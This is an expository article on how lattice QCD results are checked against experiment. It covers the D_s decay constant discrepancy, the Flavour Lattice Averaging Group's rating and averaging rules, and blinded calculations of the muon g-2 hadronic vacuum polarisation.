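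The last prediction was for the decay constants of two charmed mesons, the D⁺ and the D_s. For the D_s, the Fermilab and MILC groups published 249 MeV with an error of about 16 MeV. BaBar then measured 279 ± 26 MeV, and "we claimed that as a successful prediction", the groups recalled in *B and D Meson Decay Constants* (2009). By 2009 the errors had shrunk, and calculation and experiment no longer agreed.

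### The D_s decay constant

The decay constant f_Ds determines how readily the charm quark and strange antiquark in a D_s meson annihilate into a W boson, the carrier of the weak force, which then turns into a lepton and a neutrino. The decay rate is proportional to |V_cs|² f_Ds², where V_cs is the strength with which the weak force links charm and strange quarks. Experimenters measure the rate, take V_cs from other sources and solve for f_Ds. The measured value therefore depends on the assumption that only the W boson causes the decay.

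In 2007 the HPQCD collaboration obtained 241 ± 3 MeV for the D_s decay constant, when experiments had errors of 6 per cent or more (Follana, Davies and colleagues, *High Precision determination of the pi, K, D and D_s decay constants*). The collaboration had good grounds for confidence. The same method gave the right decay constants for the pion and kaon, and the right masses for the D and D_s to within 7 MeV. They had also tried their fitting procedure on hundreds of invented datasets, and the result was within one standard error of the true answer about 70 per cent of the time, as it should be. But these trials could not test the length r₁, which they took from earlier work as 0.321 ± 0.005 fm. The uncertainty in r₁ was the largest item in their error budget, at 1.0 per cent out of a total of 1.3 per cent.

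New data from the CLEO experiment then confirmed HPQCD's value for the D meson but contradicted its value for the D_s. Dobrescu and Kronfeld (2008), in *Accumulating evidence for nonstandard leptonic decays of D_s mesons*, averaged the D_s measurements and got 277 ± 9 MeV, 3.8 standard deviations above the lattice result. Stray photons could change the decay rate by only about 1 per cent, and explaining the discrepancy through V_cs would require a value of about 1.1, when V_cs cannot exceed 1. Doubling the lattice error would still leave a discrepancy of 3.3 standard deviations. They concluded that an undiscovered particle might be contributing to the decay, either a charged relative of the Higgs boson or a leptoquark, which would couple quarks directly to leptons.

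Other lattice groups' results agreed with HPQCD's, but their errors were several times larger, so many also agreed with experiment. The Fermilab and MILC calculation used the same MILC configurations as HPQCD and also set its scale with r₁, so it was a poor check on either the configurations or the scale.

| Date | Lattice (MeV) | Experiment (MeV) | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 249 ± 16 | 279 ± 26 | 1.0 |
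| Spring 2008 | 241 ± 3 | 277 ± 9 | 3.8 |
| Early 2010 | 241 ± 3 | 254.6 ± 5.9 | 2.1 |
| October 2010 | 248.0 ± 2.5 | 257.3 ± 5.3 | 1.6 |

The experimental value changed first. In 2009 CLEO published 259.5 MeV, with errors of 6.6 and 3.1 MeV, which *Heavy Flavor Theory* (2009) describes as a significant step towards removing the anomaly. *Precision D_s decay constant from full lattice QCD* (Davies, McNeile and colleagues, 2010) then updated the lattice value. It added two finer lattice spacings, but the lattice value changed mainly because r₁ had a new value. This value, now determined from four measured quantities, was 0.3133 ± 0.0023 fm, about 1.5 of the old standard errors below the previous one.

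A shorter r₁ makes every energy larger, which accounts for an estimated 1.5 percentage points of the 2.7 per cent rise in f_Ds. Better values for the ensembles' relative lattice spacings and better-tuned quark masses also changed the continuum extrapolation, and the correction for sea-quark masses moved in the same direction. The 2007 error budget had treated these errors as independent, but several of them had the same sign and added up.

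Experiment had to move for the puzzle to go away. Had HPQCD published 248.0 ± 2.5 MeV in 2008, the gap to 277 ± 9 would still have been 3.1 standard deviations. FLAG's 2024 review gives an average of 249.9 ± 0.5 MeV. Judged against that, the lattice value of 2007 was three of its own standard errors too low, and the experimental average of 2008 was three of its own too high. (FLAG's figure is itself a lattice result, so the second comparison assumes that no new particle is involved.)

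The tests that HPQCD had passed could not have exposed the problem. With the new r₁, the pion's decay constant stayed at 132 ± 2 MeV and the kaon's rose only from 157 to 159 MeV. *Precise Determinations of the Decay Constants of B and D mesons* (2012) explains that retuning the quark masses largely compensates for a change of scale. The D_s mass did change, rising from 1,962 ± 6 to 1,969 ± 3 MeV, against a measured 1,968.5 MeV. In hindsight the old value was a hint, but it was only one standard error low, and discrepancies of that size are too common to investigate every time.

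### How far a match reaches

Agreement between a calculated value and a measured one limits the total error in that quantity. Individual errors could still be large if they cancel each other, and an error smaller than the combined uncertainty of the two values would go undetected.

It also matters whether the group knew the answer beforehand. Suppose that a faulty method gives results scattered evenly within 10 per cent of the true value, and that anything within 3 per cent counts as a match. A single analysis then matches by luck 30 per cent of the time. With three equally defensible analyses whose results are independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, and a group that knows the answer can choose that one. This can happen without cheating if the group keeps looking for mistakes while its result disagrees with experiment and stops when it agrees. Predicting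 a quantity before it is measured avoids this bias, as does hiding the answer from the analysts. The same concern arises when people test AI agents on problems with published solutions.

Several outputs together are much harder to match by luck. Nine independent outputs would all match by luck with a probability of 0.3⁹, or about 1 in 50,000. But outputs computed from the same configurations, with the same scale, are not independent, so the nine matches of 2003 or of 2008 are stronger evidence than a single match but weaker evidence than nine independent ones.

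When a calculation of one quantity agrees with experiment, that supports a calculation of another only for the errors that affect both. The pion's decay constant tests the configurations and the sea quarks that f_Ds also relies on, but it barely tests the treatment of the charm quark, whose large mass makes the errors from the grid much bigger. The D meson is a better guide to the B meson, because theorists treat the two in nearly the same way. Calculations that gave correct hadron masses still gave values of the axial charge that were too low, since calculating a mass doesn't involve inserting a current between two nucleon states.

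Finally, a measurement can serve only one purpose at a time. A 2010 paper combined the lattice value of f_Ds with the measured decay rate to obtain V_cs = 1.010 ± 0.022. The same rate can test the lattice calculation if V_cs is known and there are no new particles, or reveal new particles if the lattice calculation is right. In 2008, the case for new particles depended on a lattice error bar that other measurements had supported, but they had not tested its weakest point.

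## Averaging by the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group

An experimenter who wants to turn a measured D_s decay rate into a value of V_cs needs one decay constant with one error. Lattice groups have published several, computed with different discretisations, box sizes and quark masses, and each group estimates its errors in its own way. Physicists founded the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group (FLAG) in November 2007 to review such results and tell non-specialists the best current lattice value.

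A parallel effort by Jack Laiho, Enrico Lunghi and Ruth Van de Water covered heavy quarks as well as light ones. *Quark Flavor Physics Review* (2014) describes how the two efforts merged into a group of 28 people. FLAG's second edition, *Review of lattice results concerning low energy particle physics* (2013), explains that FLAG rates calculations as well as averaging them because people often drew conclusions about physics from lattice results without assessing the calculations critically.

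The sixth edition, the 2024 review by Aoki and colleagues, has 31 authors. An advisory board of five, from America, Europe and Asia/Oceania, helps settle disputes and approves the final text. An editorial board of three coordinates the work, and eight working groups each review one set of quantities. The members of a working group must belong to different lattice collaborations, and authors generally do not rate their own papers. FLAG also consults each collaboration about the ratings of its calculation. For the last two editions, it has also sought outside reviewers, usually one lattice expert and one theorist from another field for each section. The reviewers are not anonymous, and they discuss their comments with the working group.

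These rules limit conflicts of interest but cannot remove them, because few people outside the field know enough to rate the calculations. The working group on the strong coupling has three members. One of them, Peter Petreczky, is an author of a calculation that enters the group's average, so only the other two can rate it.

The process is also slow. The 2024 edition covers papers that appeared by 30 April 2024, but the 437-page version that Aoki and colleagues published in *Physical Review D* is dated 2026. FLAG updates its website more often.

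### Stars, circles and squares

The group gives each calculation a green star, a green circle or a red square for each main source of systematic error. A star means that the simulations allow satisfactory control of the error. A circle means that they allow a reasonable estimate, which could be improved. A single red square excludes the result from the average.

The table gives the standard thresholds in the 2024 edition. M is the lightest pion mass in the simulations and L is the width of the largest box at that mass. Anything that meets neither standard gets a red square.

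| | Green star | Green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Pion mass | M below 200 MeV, with at least three masses; or two masses, one within 10 MeV of 135 MeV and the other below 200 MeV | M from 200 to 400 MeV, with at least three masses; or two masses, with M below 200 MeV; or one mass within 10 MeV of 135 MeV |
| Lattice spacing | At least three spacings, at least two of them below 0.1 fm, and (a_max/a_min)² ≥ 2 | At least two spacings, at least one of them below 0.1 fm, and (a_max/a_min)² ≥ 1.4 |
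| Box size | (M/200 MeV)² exp(4 − ML) < 1, or at least three box sizes | (M/200 MeV)² exp(3 − ML) < 1, or at least two box sizes |

The rule for lattice spacings assumes that the leading error is proportional to a². If it is proportional to a, the group requires one more spacing. The rule for boxes is based on chiral perturbation theory, where the effect of the box is roughly proportional to M² exp(−ML). With pions at their real mass, a single box must be about 4.7 fm wide for a star and 3.2 fm for a circle. With pions at 200 MeV, the widths are about 3.9 and 3.0 fm. Every box must also be wider than 2 fm.

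Some quantities have extra or stricter criteria. For nucleons, the upper limit on the pion mass for a circle is 300 MeV. FLAG also gives nucleon calculations a separate rating for excited states, which it has made more demanding since 2019.

A calculation can earn a star and still have a large error, because the thresholds are the same for most quantities, though some are much more sensitive to the size of the box than others. BMW's usual box would easily earn a star at the real pion mass, yet the correction for its size was nearly three times the final error bar on the HVP. (FLAG does not average the HVP, for which theorists have a separate consensus.)

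Vladikas (2015) explains in *FLAG* that a star in the second edition meant that a paper's authors had estimated an error satisfactorily and had it under control. Since 2016 the symbols have indicated only whether the simulation parameters make good control possible, and the working groups discuss the quality of the analysis in the text. This separates facts that anyone can look up, such as the number of lattice spacings, from opinions about a fit, which experts may dispute, so two people who apply the table to the same paper should arrive at the same symbols.

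The drawback is that a poor analysis of adequate simulations can earn good ratings. The group in the earlier example drew a straight line through results at 0.12 and 0.09 fm and got 98.83 when the true answer was 100. It used two spacings, one below 0.1 fm, and (0.12/0.09)² is 1.78, so it gets a green circle. A member of the working group has to notice the problem when reading the paper.

FLAG occasionally leaves out a result with no red squares, for instance because the error budget is obviously incomplete. It also requires results to be published in a peer-reviewed journal, except for straightforward updates of published results. It averages calculations separately according to which sea quarks they include, and no longer counts quenched calculations except in work on the strong coupling.

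### Combining the results

Suppose that M results x₁, x₂, … have survived. (M now stands for the number of results.) FLAG first combines the statistical and systematic errors of each one into a total error σᵢ, by adding their squares and taking the square root. Each result then gets a weight

ωᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²),

and the average is x_av = Σ ωᵢxᵢ. A result with half the error of another counts four times as much.

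Next FLAG checks whether the results scatter more than their errors allow. It computes

χ² = Σ (xᵢ − x_av)²/σᵢ²

and divides by the number of degrees of freedom, M − 1. If the ratio is above 1, it stretches every error bar by S = √(χ²/dof), where dof is that number.

The length r₁, whose revision helped to resolve the D_s puzzle, shows how much stretching the error can matter. For simulations that include charm in the sea, FLAG averages 0.3037 ± 0.0025 fm from the TUMQCD collaboration and 0.3112 ± 0.0030 fm from HPQCD. The weights are 0.59 and 0.41, which gives 0.3068 fm. If the results were independent, the error without stretching would be 0.0019 fm. But they differ by 0.0075 fm, which makes S = 1.92, so FLAG stretches the error to 0.0037 fm. This is larger than the error on either result, which is sensible when the two disagree and nobody knows why.

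With so few results, S is a crude check. If two groups had both underestimated their errors by a factor of two, then about 38 per cent of the time their results would still be close enough together that S would not enlarge the error on the average.

Results can also share errors, most obviously when two groups use the same configurations. FLAG handles this with a prescription due to Michael Schmelling. Let σᵢ;ⱼ be the part of the error on result i that comes from sources it shares with result j, again combined through the sum of squares. The covariance matrix is then

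Cᵢᵢ = σᵢ², and Cᵢⱼ = σᵢ;ⱼ σⱼ;ᵢ for i ≠ j,

and the error of the average follows from

σ_av² = Σᵢ Σⱼ ωᵢ ωⱼ Cᵢⱼ.

Whenever there is reason to think that two calculations share a source of error, FLAG treats that part as fully correlated.

Take two results, 100.0 ± 1.0 and 101.0 ± 1.0, where 0.8 of each error comes from a shared source. The weights are equal, so the average is 100.5. The off-diagonal element of C is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and

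σ_av² = ¼(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.64) = 0.82.

The error is therefore 0.91. Treating the two as independent would give 0.71. Each result has an unshared error of 0.6, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and averaging reduces only that part. The average of ten such results would have an error of 0.82, and adding more could not bring it below the shared error of 0.8.

FLAG uses the covariance matrix to calculate the error of the average, but not the weights. Weights that minimise the error can be negative when correlations are strong. For 100 ± 1 and 103 ± 2, with 0.9 and 1.8 of the errors shared, the second result would get a negative weight and the average would be 98.9, below both results. FLAG's weights give 100.6 ± 1.1. The error is again larger than that of the more precise result alone, so the method wastes some information, but a slightly wrong guess about the correlation cannot move the average outside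 the range of the data.

The stretching factor also ignores correlations, but here the effect is less cautious, because disagreements between calculations with a shared error look milder than they are. In the example with 100.0 and 101.0, only the unshared errors can make the results differ, so their difference should typically be about 0.85. FLAG's χ² instead compares the difference with 1.41, the figure for independent results.

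A more serious weakness is that FLAG can account for a shared error only if someone suspects it. Otherwise, FLAG sets the correlation to zero. If the 0.8 in the example had come from an unnoticed flaw in a common method, the average of ten results would have an apparent error of 0.32 but a real error of 0.82. The low values of the nucleon's axial charge had a flaw of this kind.

### How far the finest grid is from the answer

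The thresholds for lattice spacing take no account of how strongly the results depend on it. FLAG has therefore begun to compute

δ(a) = |Q(a) − Q(0)| / σ_Q,

where Q(a) is the result at spacing a, Q(0) is the value extrapolated to zero spacing, and σ_Q is the error on Q(0). At the finest spacing, a large δ means that the extrapolation has moved the answer by many times its final error. The claimed precision then depends on the fitted formula being very nearly right.

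In the 2024 edition, working groups try to compute δ for every calculation that enters an average, but a large value does not exclude anything. A group may choose to multiply the error by

s = max[1, 1 + 2(δ − 3)/3]

before averaging. This leaves the error alone up to δ = 3 and triples it at δ = 6. The enlarged error affects only the average, and FLAG's tables and plots still show the original.

The working group on scale setting, which averages quantities used to find the lattice spacing, applied the factor to √t₀/w₀, a ratio of two lengths used for this purpose. The ETM collaboration had reported 0.82930 ± 0.00065, and the group multiplied this error by 12.3, which corresponds to a δ of about 20. The only other result was HPQCD's 0.835 ± 0.008. Inflation reduced ETM's weight in the average from over 99 per cent to about half. The average became 0.832 ± 0.006, and its error was roughly ten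 times the one FLAG had given in an earlier update.

The test is useful as a warning, but it cannot distinguish a good extrapolation from a bad one. If each simulation in the earlier example has an error of 0.1, the straight line through two spacings gives 98.83 ± 0.26. The result at 0.09 fm is 98.23, so δ is 2.3 and the error is not enlarged, even though the answer is more than four standard errors too low. The correct curve, fitted to four spacings down to 0.048 fm, gives 100.00 ± 0.18. Its δ is 3.5, and FLAG's factor would enlarge its error by 35 per cent. The better calculation has the larger δ partly because its error is smaller, and δ increases as the error decreases.

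Groups have started to apply the test to their own results. *Determination of $\alpha_S$ in the $SU(3)$ Yang-Mills theory* (2026) uses it, along with the ratio (a_max/a_min)², to compare two ways of calculating how the strong coupling changes with distance. Its version takes Q at the finest spacing from the fitted curve instead of the simulation, so that a chance fluctuation in one data point does not change δ.

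### Averages and estimates

FLAG calls a number an "average" if it comes from the formulas or from a single calculation that meets all the criteria. Where its members think the formulas would leave out some of the uncertainty, they instead publish an "estimate" or a range based on their own judgement.

The strong coupling is the main example. Lattice groups compute it at fairly low energies and convert it, through a series of corrections, to its value at the mass of the Z boson. They know only the first few terms of the series, and the error from the missing ones is hard to judge. Two groups analysed the same lattice data on the force between heavy quarks and got 0.1184 ± 0.0009 and 0.1167 (+0.0011/−0.0006). The results differed because the groups handled the series differently. FLAG took the difference as its uncertainty and quoted 0.1178 ± 0.0017 for this method. For another method, it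 replaced the published error of 0.0011 with one of 0.0036.

The final figure is 0.1183 ± 0.0007. A weighted average of all six methods would have had an error about 25 per cent smaller. FLAG instead used the error from the three calculations whose errors come more from random sampling than from the missing terms, because only a statistical error has an obvious meaning as a probability. According to Vladikas, a majority of the members settled on an error of 0.0012 for the second edition. *Lattice determinations of the strong coupling* (2021) notes that some individual calculations have smaller published errors than the average. FLAG quotes a larger error because it does not trust all of the published ones, though the people who did those calculations may think it is discarding information.

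Estimates therefore depend on who makes them, and a different committee might have chosen 0.0005 or 0.0010. But FLAG publishes its reasoning for each method, so a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation with different error estimates.

### Limits that FLAG acknowledges

Aoki and colleagues call the rating criteria "subjective and evolving". In the first edition, the group gave a red square to every result that used a one-loop calculation (the lowest order of correction) to convert lattice quantities to standard conventions. By the second edition, the group had decided that this was too strict, and it accepted such results if they came with a reasonable error estimate. It has tightened other criteria as simulations improved.

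The criteria for the strong coupling also depend on what groups can currently achieve. FLAG acknowledges in its review that some of the limits for a green circle "are not very stringent", and explains that few calculations would satisfy stricter ones. FLAG's working group wrote in *The strong coupling constant* (2022) that there were signs the criteria might need revision, but the core limits stayed the same in 2024. FLAG met in Edinburgh in May 2026 to discuss the state of the field and its future directions as a group.

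A calculation can also meet every criterion and still understate its error. One calculation of a parameter related to the strong coupling, in the theory without quarks, earned three stars and reported an error of 1.6 per cent. The working group then found that, for the definition of the coupling used in that work, the missing terms alone left an ambiguity of about 5 per cent. It wrote that the formal criteria had not captured the problem, and tripled the error. The group found the problem by working through the theory of that particular method, which takes far more expertise than applying a table of criteria.

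FLAG does not rate every source of error. Its review discusses the problem that BMW's reviewers raised with the mass of the Ω baryon, but gives no rating for it and takes the collaborations' error estimates "at face value".

FLAG writes that people should have less confidence in an average that comes entirely or mostly from one calculation than in one where several different approaches agree. This difference in confidence "cannot be quantified", and the quoted error does not include it.

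The FLAG review gives two values for B₅, a number that describes one way in which undiscovered particles could turn a kaon into its antiparticle. For simulations without charm quarks in the sea, FLAG combines three calculations and gives 0.691 ± 0.014. For simulations with charm, it has only one calculation, which gives 0.49 ± 0.04. The two values are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. Charm quarks in the sea usually have very little effect on such quantities, so at least one of the errors is probably much too small. Someone who looked up only the second value would see an error of 9 per cent and a calculation that had passed every criterion.

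Calculations of the scale-setting quantities also disagree. For the simulations with charm, the stretching factors are 1.8 for √t₀, 1.7 for w₀, 1.3 for r₀ and 1.9 for r₁. The group suspects a difference between discretisations but has too few independent results to be sure. Three of the five calculations behind its combined value of w₀ use the same staggered configurations.

### Drifting towards the average

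Tsang (2025), in *Status and outlook of quark flavour physics*, argues that lattice results now attract so much attention from outside the field that even well-explored quantities need careful scrutiny. Tsang also proposes benchmark quantities that would let groups compare intermediate results. When two calculations disagree, these could help locate the step that went wrong, which comparing only the final numbers cannot do.

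A published average may also influence the results that later go into it. A group may look for mistakes only until its result agrees with the average, as it might with a known measurement, and this would pull new results towards the old average.

Suppose the true value is 100 and the first published result is 103 ± 1. Four more groups then do the calculation without being influenced by the first result, and for simplicity each gets exactly 100, also with an error of 1. The average of all five is 100.6. Because the first result disagrees with the others, FLAG stretches the error on the average by a factor of 1.34, to 0.6. The average is then one standard error from the true value.

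Now suppose that each new group unconsciously makes choices that move its answer halfway towards the current average. The four report 101.5, 101.1, 100.9 and 100.8, and the average is 101.5. The results scatter less than before, so the error is not stretched and is only 0.45. The average is now more than three standard errors too high, and the good agreement makes it look more reliable. Neither the stretching factor nor the covariance matrix can correct for this, because both are applied to the published results as they stand.

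Nobody knows how strong this effect is in lattice QCD. The disagreements over scale setting are some evidence that it is not overwhelming, since TUMQCD published its value of r₁ in 2022 even though HPQCD's earlier value was 2.5 of HPQCD's standard errors higher. FLAG's ratings offer some protection, because they depend on the simulation parameters and not on how close a result is to the average. But the choices that could cause drift, such as which points to fit and when to stop looking for errors, are part of the analysis, which the ratings have not covered since 2016. A group can guard against drift by making those choices before it knows its answer.

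## Blind analysis and the magnetism of the muon

In a blind analysis, researchers alter their data by a hidden factor, settle every step of the method on the altered data, and only then remove the factor. They cannot steer their result towards a known value because they do not know how far they are from it. Several lattice groups adopted blinding for the hadronic vacuum polarisation (HVP). In 2020 a lattice result for the HVP contradicted the accepted value, so anyone who repeated the calculation knew in advance which answer would support which side.

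### The muon's anomaly

The muon is a short-lived particle that behaves like an electron but is about 207 times as heavy. It acts as a tiny magnet, and physicists express the magnet's strength with a number, g. In Dirac's quantum theory, g is exactly 2. Other particles that briefly appear around the muon raise g slightly, and physicists call the fractional excess, a = (g − 2)/2, the anomaly.

Gorringe (2026) traces the measurements back to 1957, when an experiment found g = 2.00 ± 0.10. A few years later, physicists at CERN measured the anomaly directly and got 0.001145 ± 0.000022. In modern experiments, muons circle in a magnetic ring, and their magnetic direction turns slightly faster than their direction of travel. The difference between the two rates gives the anomaly. Brookhaven National Laboratory measured it to 0.54 parts per million about twenty years ago. Fermilab's final result,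 from June 2025, has an error of 0.127 parts per million.

Stokes and colleagues list the contributions to the predicted value. Figures from here to the end of the section are in units of 10⁻¹⁰ unless stated otherwise.

| Contribution | Value |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetism | 11,658,471.88 ± 0.02 |
| Weak force | 15.44 ± 0.04 |
| HVP | 704.5 ± 6.1 |
| Light-by-light scattering | 11.55 ± 0.99 |
| Total | 11,659,203.3 ± 6.2 |

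The HVP arises when the muon emits and reabsorbs a photon that turns into quarks and gluons on the way. It makes up about 0.006 per cent of the anomaly and accounts for nearly all of the uncertainty. (The 704.5 includes small higher-order corrections, which lower it by 8.7. The figures for the HVP elsewhere in this section leave them out.)

### The route through electron-positron collisions

For decades physicists obtained the HVP from measurements. When an electron and a positron annihilate, they form a photon, which can turn into hadrons. Quantum theory relates the rate of this process to the effect of the same fluctuation on a muon:

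HVP = (αm/3π)² ∫ ds K(s) R(s)/s²

Here s is the square of the collision energy, m is the muon's mass, α is about 1/137, and K(s) is a known function. The ratio R(s) is the measured rate of hadron production divided by a simple reference rate. The factor 1/s² gives low energies the most weight, and about three quarters of the total comes from collisions that produce just two pions. A 1 per cent error in the two-pion rate therefore shifts the HVP by about 5.

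The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative, which began in 2017, brings theorists and experimenters together to agree on a single prediction. Its first white paper, in 2020, used this route and gave an HVP of 693.1 ± 4.0. Two of the main experiments, BaBar in California and KLOE in Italy, already disagreed about the two-pion rate, so the Initiative enlarged its uncertainty.

In 2021 Fermilab's first result confirmed Brookhaven's. The measured anomaly was then 25.1 ± 5.9 above the prediction, or 4.2 standard deviations, and many physicists hoped that an undiscovered particle was responsible.

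### One lattice result against the consensus

BMW's 2020 calculation gave 707.5 ± 5.5, which reduced the gap between prediction and measurement to 1.5 standard deviations. BMW was the first lattice group to reach a precision close to that of the electron-positron route. Earlier lattice results had errors so large that most agreed with both the accepted HVP and the value needed to match the muon experiments.

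There were good reasons to doubt BMW's result. No other group had reached this precision, and the largest source of uncertainty was the continuum extrapolation, which is hard for outsiders to check. The result also conflicted with measurements from several experiments. The Theory Initiative did not use lattice results for its 2020 prediction because it considered the methods not yet mature enough for the precision required.

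The disagreement was also hard to interpret. BMW's value was 2.1 standard deviations above the consensus, and chance alone produces a difference at least that large about one time in 28. Other lattice groups could not quickly determine which value was right by computing the whole HVP, because their error ranges would have included both.

### A window in time

They could settle it for part of the HVP. The HVP is a sum over time separations t of the correlation C(t) between quark currents, multiplied by a known weight w(t). Discretisation errors are large at short times, and noise and the finite size of the box reduce accuracy at long times, so the times in between are much easier to calculate.

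The RBC and UKQCD collaborations, which work together, introduced "window" quantities in 2018 to isolate that region. *An update of Euclidean windows of the hadronic vacuum polarization*, by Blum, Boyle and colleagues (2023), gives the definition. For the standard intermediate window, the program multiplies each term of the sum by

W(t) = ½ [tanh((t − 0.4)/0.15) − tanh((t − 1.0)/0.15)],

with t in femtometres (fm). This factor is 0.96 at t = 0.7 fm, one half at 0.4 and 1.0 fm, and only 0.02 at 0.1 and 1.3 fm. A sharp cut-off would depend on where the grid points happened to fall, so the edges are smooth. The window contains about a third of the HVP.

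Electron-positron data give the same quantity, because

C(t) = (1/12π²) ∫ dE E² R(E²) exp(−Et),

where E is the collision energy. The exponential suppresses high energies more strongly as t grows. Compared with an energy of 0.775 GeV, where two-pion production peaks, it suppresses 2 GeV by a further factor of 12 at t = 0.4 fm and of about 500 at 1 fm. Comparing several windows can therefore indicate which energies a disagreement comes from.

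In the intermediate window, BMW's 2020 result differed from the electron-positron value by 3.7 standard deviations. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 4,000 times. The conflict was much clearer than in the full HVP, and other lattice groups could test it.

### Hiding the answer from five groups

RBC and UKQCD were well placed to do so because they use domain-wall quarks, so their result does not depend on the staggered quarks that BMW uses. But they had published a value for the light-quark part of the window in 2018, and they knew that a higher new value would support BMW and a lower one would support the electron-positron data. Blum and colleagues considered it crucial to work blind.

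They replaced the true correlation C₀(t) on each ensemble with

C_b(t) = (b₀ + b₁a² + b₂a⁴) C₀(t),

where a is the lattice spacing. The three coefficients were random and secret. The collaboration drew b₀ from a bell curve centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. That is enough to move the light-quark part, about 206, by some 40 units, when the dispute was over about 6. The other two terms were much smaller, at most 5 per cent and 0.25 per cent on the coarsest of the three main grids. One member, Christoph Lehner, ran the program that generated and applied the coefficients. Lehner could see the seed of the random numbers but not, directly, the coefficients themselves.

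The collaboration used three hidden coefficients because it had already shared its data for two of the three lattice spacings. Anyone could have divided the new correlations by the old ones to find the blinding factor at those two spacings. Two factors would have been enough to determine one or two coefficients, but not three.

The extra protection was weak. A straight line in a² through the two known factors gives b₀ with an error of b₂a₁²a₂², where a₁ and a₂ are the two spacings. With the limits above, this is at most 0.14 per cent, or about 0.3 on a value of 206. A determined member could therefore have nearly unblinded the analysis. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could get around the procedure with enough effort, or recompute the correlations from the stored configurations. They aimed to protect people acting in good faith from psychological bias.

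The collaboration then divided its analysts into five groups with no members in common. Each group received data with its own secret coefficients and chose its method without talking to the others. The choices turned out quite different:

- Group A corrected each point for the size of the box with a theoretical formula, then averaged three straight-line extrapolations in a².
- Group B fitted all the ensembles at once, with terms for the spacing, the box and the quark masses.
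- Group C extrapolated six points to a common limit and tried including an a⁴ term or dropping the coarsest grid.
- Group D required 18 points to share one limit and discarded a type of fit that described the data poorly.
- Group E used a global fit that took all its corrections from the simulations themselves.

Next the groups compared results in pairs without revealing the true scale. Suppose that group A's hidden factor is 1.10 and group B's is 0.95, and that both methods would give 206 on the true data. A then gets 226.6 and B gets 195.7, so the groups cannot tell from these results whether their methods agree. They exchange data, and A runs its unchanged analysis on B's. If A gets 196.7 where B got 195.7, the methods differ by about half a per cent, and neither group has learned the true value.

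All five results agreed within their total errors. The groups had used two versions of the quark current, a "local" one on a single grid point and a "conserved" one spread over neighbouring points. In the discussions, they found that correlations built only from local currents had much larger discretisation errors than those with one of each. They also found that the correction for the size of the box affected the continuum limit, since the finest grid covered a larger box than the other two.

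The collaboration used these findings to agree on one method. They would always include an a⁴ term for the purely local data, use the theoretical formula for the box, and perform eight fits. The result would be the midpoint between the highest and lowest answers, and the extrapolation error would be half the distance between them. The members then received the true data and reran the whole analysis without changing the method. They presented the result at a workshop in Edinburgh in 2022 and published the same numbers the following year.

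### The result, and why the 2018 value was lower

The window was 235.56(65)(50), with the statistical error first and the systematic error second. An evaluation based on electron-positron data, published shortly before, had given 229.4(1.4). The difference is 6.2 ± 1.6, or 3.8 standard deviations. The new value agreed with BMW's and with two other lattice results from 2022, by the Mainz and ETMC groups.

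The light-quark part accounts for 206.46 ± 0.69 of the total. In 2018 the same collaboration found 202.9 ± 1.4 for this part. With the same smaller contributions added, the 2018 value gives a window of about 232.0, which is 1.3 standard deviations from the electron-positron result and no sign of a conflict.

The difference came from the continuum extrapolation. The 2018 calculation had one data point at each of two lattice spacings, about 0.114 and 0.084 fm, which was too few to reveal a curve. The 2023 calculation added a spacing of about 0.073 fm. At each of the three spacings it used two versions of the current, two ways of normalising the current and two forms of the weight w(t), giving 24 points in all. When the collaboration repeated the old two-point extrapolation with its better data, it got an answer consistent with the old one. More samples alone would therefore have reproduced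 the 2018 value with a smaller error.

The 24 points are not fully independent, because they come from only three main ensembles. The finest of these had just 33 configurations, so the collaboration treated distant regions of each grid as nearly separate samples to get a usable statistical error. The extra points help mainly because different versions of the current converge to the same limit at different rates, so a wrong extrapolation formula is likely to make their results disagree.

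Comparing light-quark parts also requires an agreed definition of a world without isospin breaking, because no experiment can measure the pion's mass in such a world. Blum and colleagues therefore ran the analysis with both their own definition and BMW's. BMW's definition gave 206.36, practically the same result as their own.

Nobody can know whether the collaboration would have reached the same value without blinding. But its new result moved about two standard deviations away from its earlier one and towards BMW's, so if the analysts had known their answer throughout, a sceptic could reasonably have suspected them of following the other lattice groups.

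Blinding also kept the collaboration from fine-tuning its method, because it had to choose the method on data distorted by the artificial a⁴ term. The term could change a group's result by up to 0.25 per cent, or about 0.5 on the light-quark part, which is not much less than the final error. The published value does not include this distortion, because every group reran its analysis on the true data. Blum and colleagues may blind the data with only a constant factor in future.

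### Errors from before the blinding

Lehner applied the hidden factors to finished correlations, and all five groups received the same underlying correlations. If a mistake in the program had made every C₀(t) 1 per cent too small, all five groups would still have agreed, and the window would have been about 2 too low, more than twice its quoted error. Likewise, five AI agents working blind from the same faulty file could all be wrong.

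The groups also shared the lattice spacings and quark masses, although two separate teams within the collaboration had determined these by different methods. Only the light-quark part was new, and the remaining 29.1 of the 235.56 came from the 2018 calculation.

Another shared assumption concerned the length scale. RBC and UKQCD's definition uses the mass of the Ω baryon, and BMW's 2020 definition uses a length that BMW derived from the same particle, so neither the blinding nor the choice between the two definitions could have revealed the possible distortion of the Ω mass that BMW's reviewers later raised.

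Blinding keeps researchers from choosing a method because of the answer it gives, but they can still choose a bad method. For example, a blinded group calculating the nucleon's axial charge would have obtained the same low value as everyone else if it had trusted the flat stretch in its data.

The agreement on the window is convincing because other checks cover these gaps. BMW, Mainz and RBC/UKQCD represent quarks on the lattice in three different ways, and they generated their configurations separately, so a mistake in one group's correlations would not have affected the others.

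### From a window to a new consensus

The window accounted for only about 6 units of the 25-unit gap between prediction and measurement. Most of the rest had to come from longer times, where the calculation is harder.

BMW's 2024 calculation covered the whole range and was blind from the start. Stokes and colleagues report that the group multiplied all its HVP data by unknown random numbers and removed these factors only when the analysis was final and the manuscript almost complete. For the tail beyond 2.8 fm, the group worked with DMZ, a team specializing in electron-positron data. The tail depends on low collision energies, where the experiments agree with each other. The two teams tried both including and excluding disputed data, which doubled the error on the tail but had a negligible effect on the total.

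BMW made the changes prompted by peer review after it had seen its result, so the final value, 715.1 ± 3.4, is not simply the one that the frozen method produced. The group did carry out the new scale analysis blind. Tóth (2026), in *The Muon g-2 HVP contribution from the BMW/DMZ collaboration*, describes the result as recently published in *Nature*.

Mainz and RBC/UKQCD completed their own calculations of the long-time part in late 2024. Their totals agree with BMW's, with larger errors.

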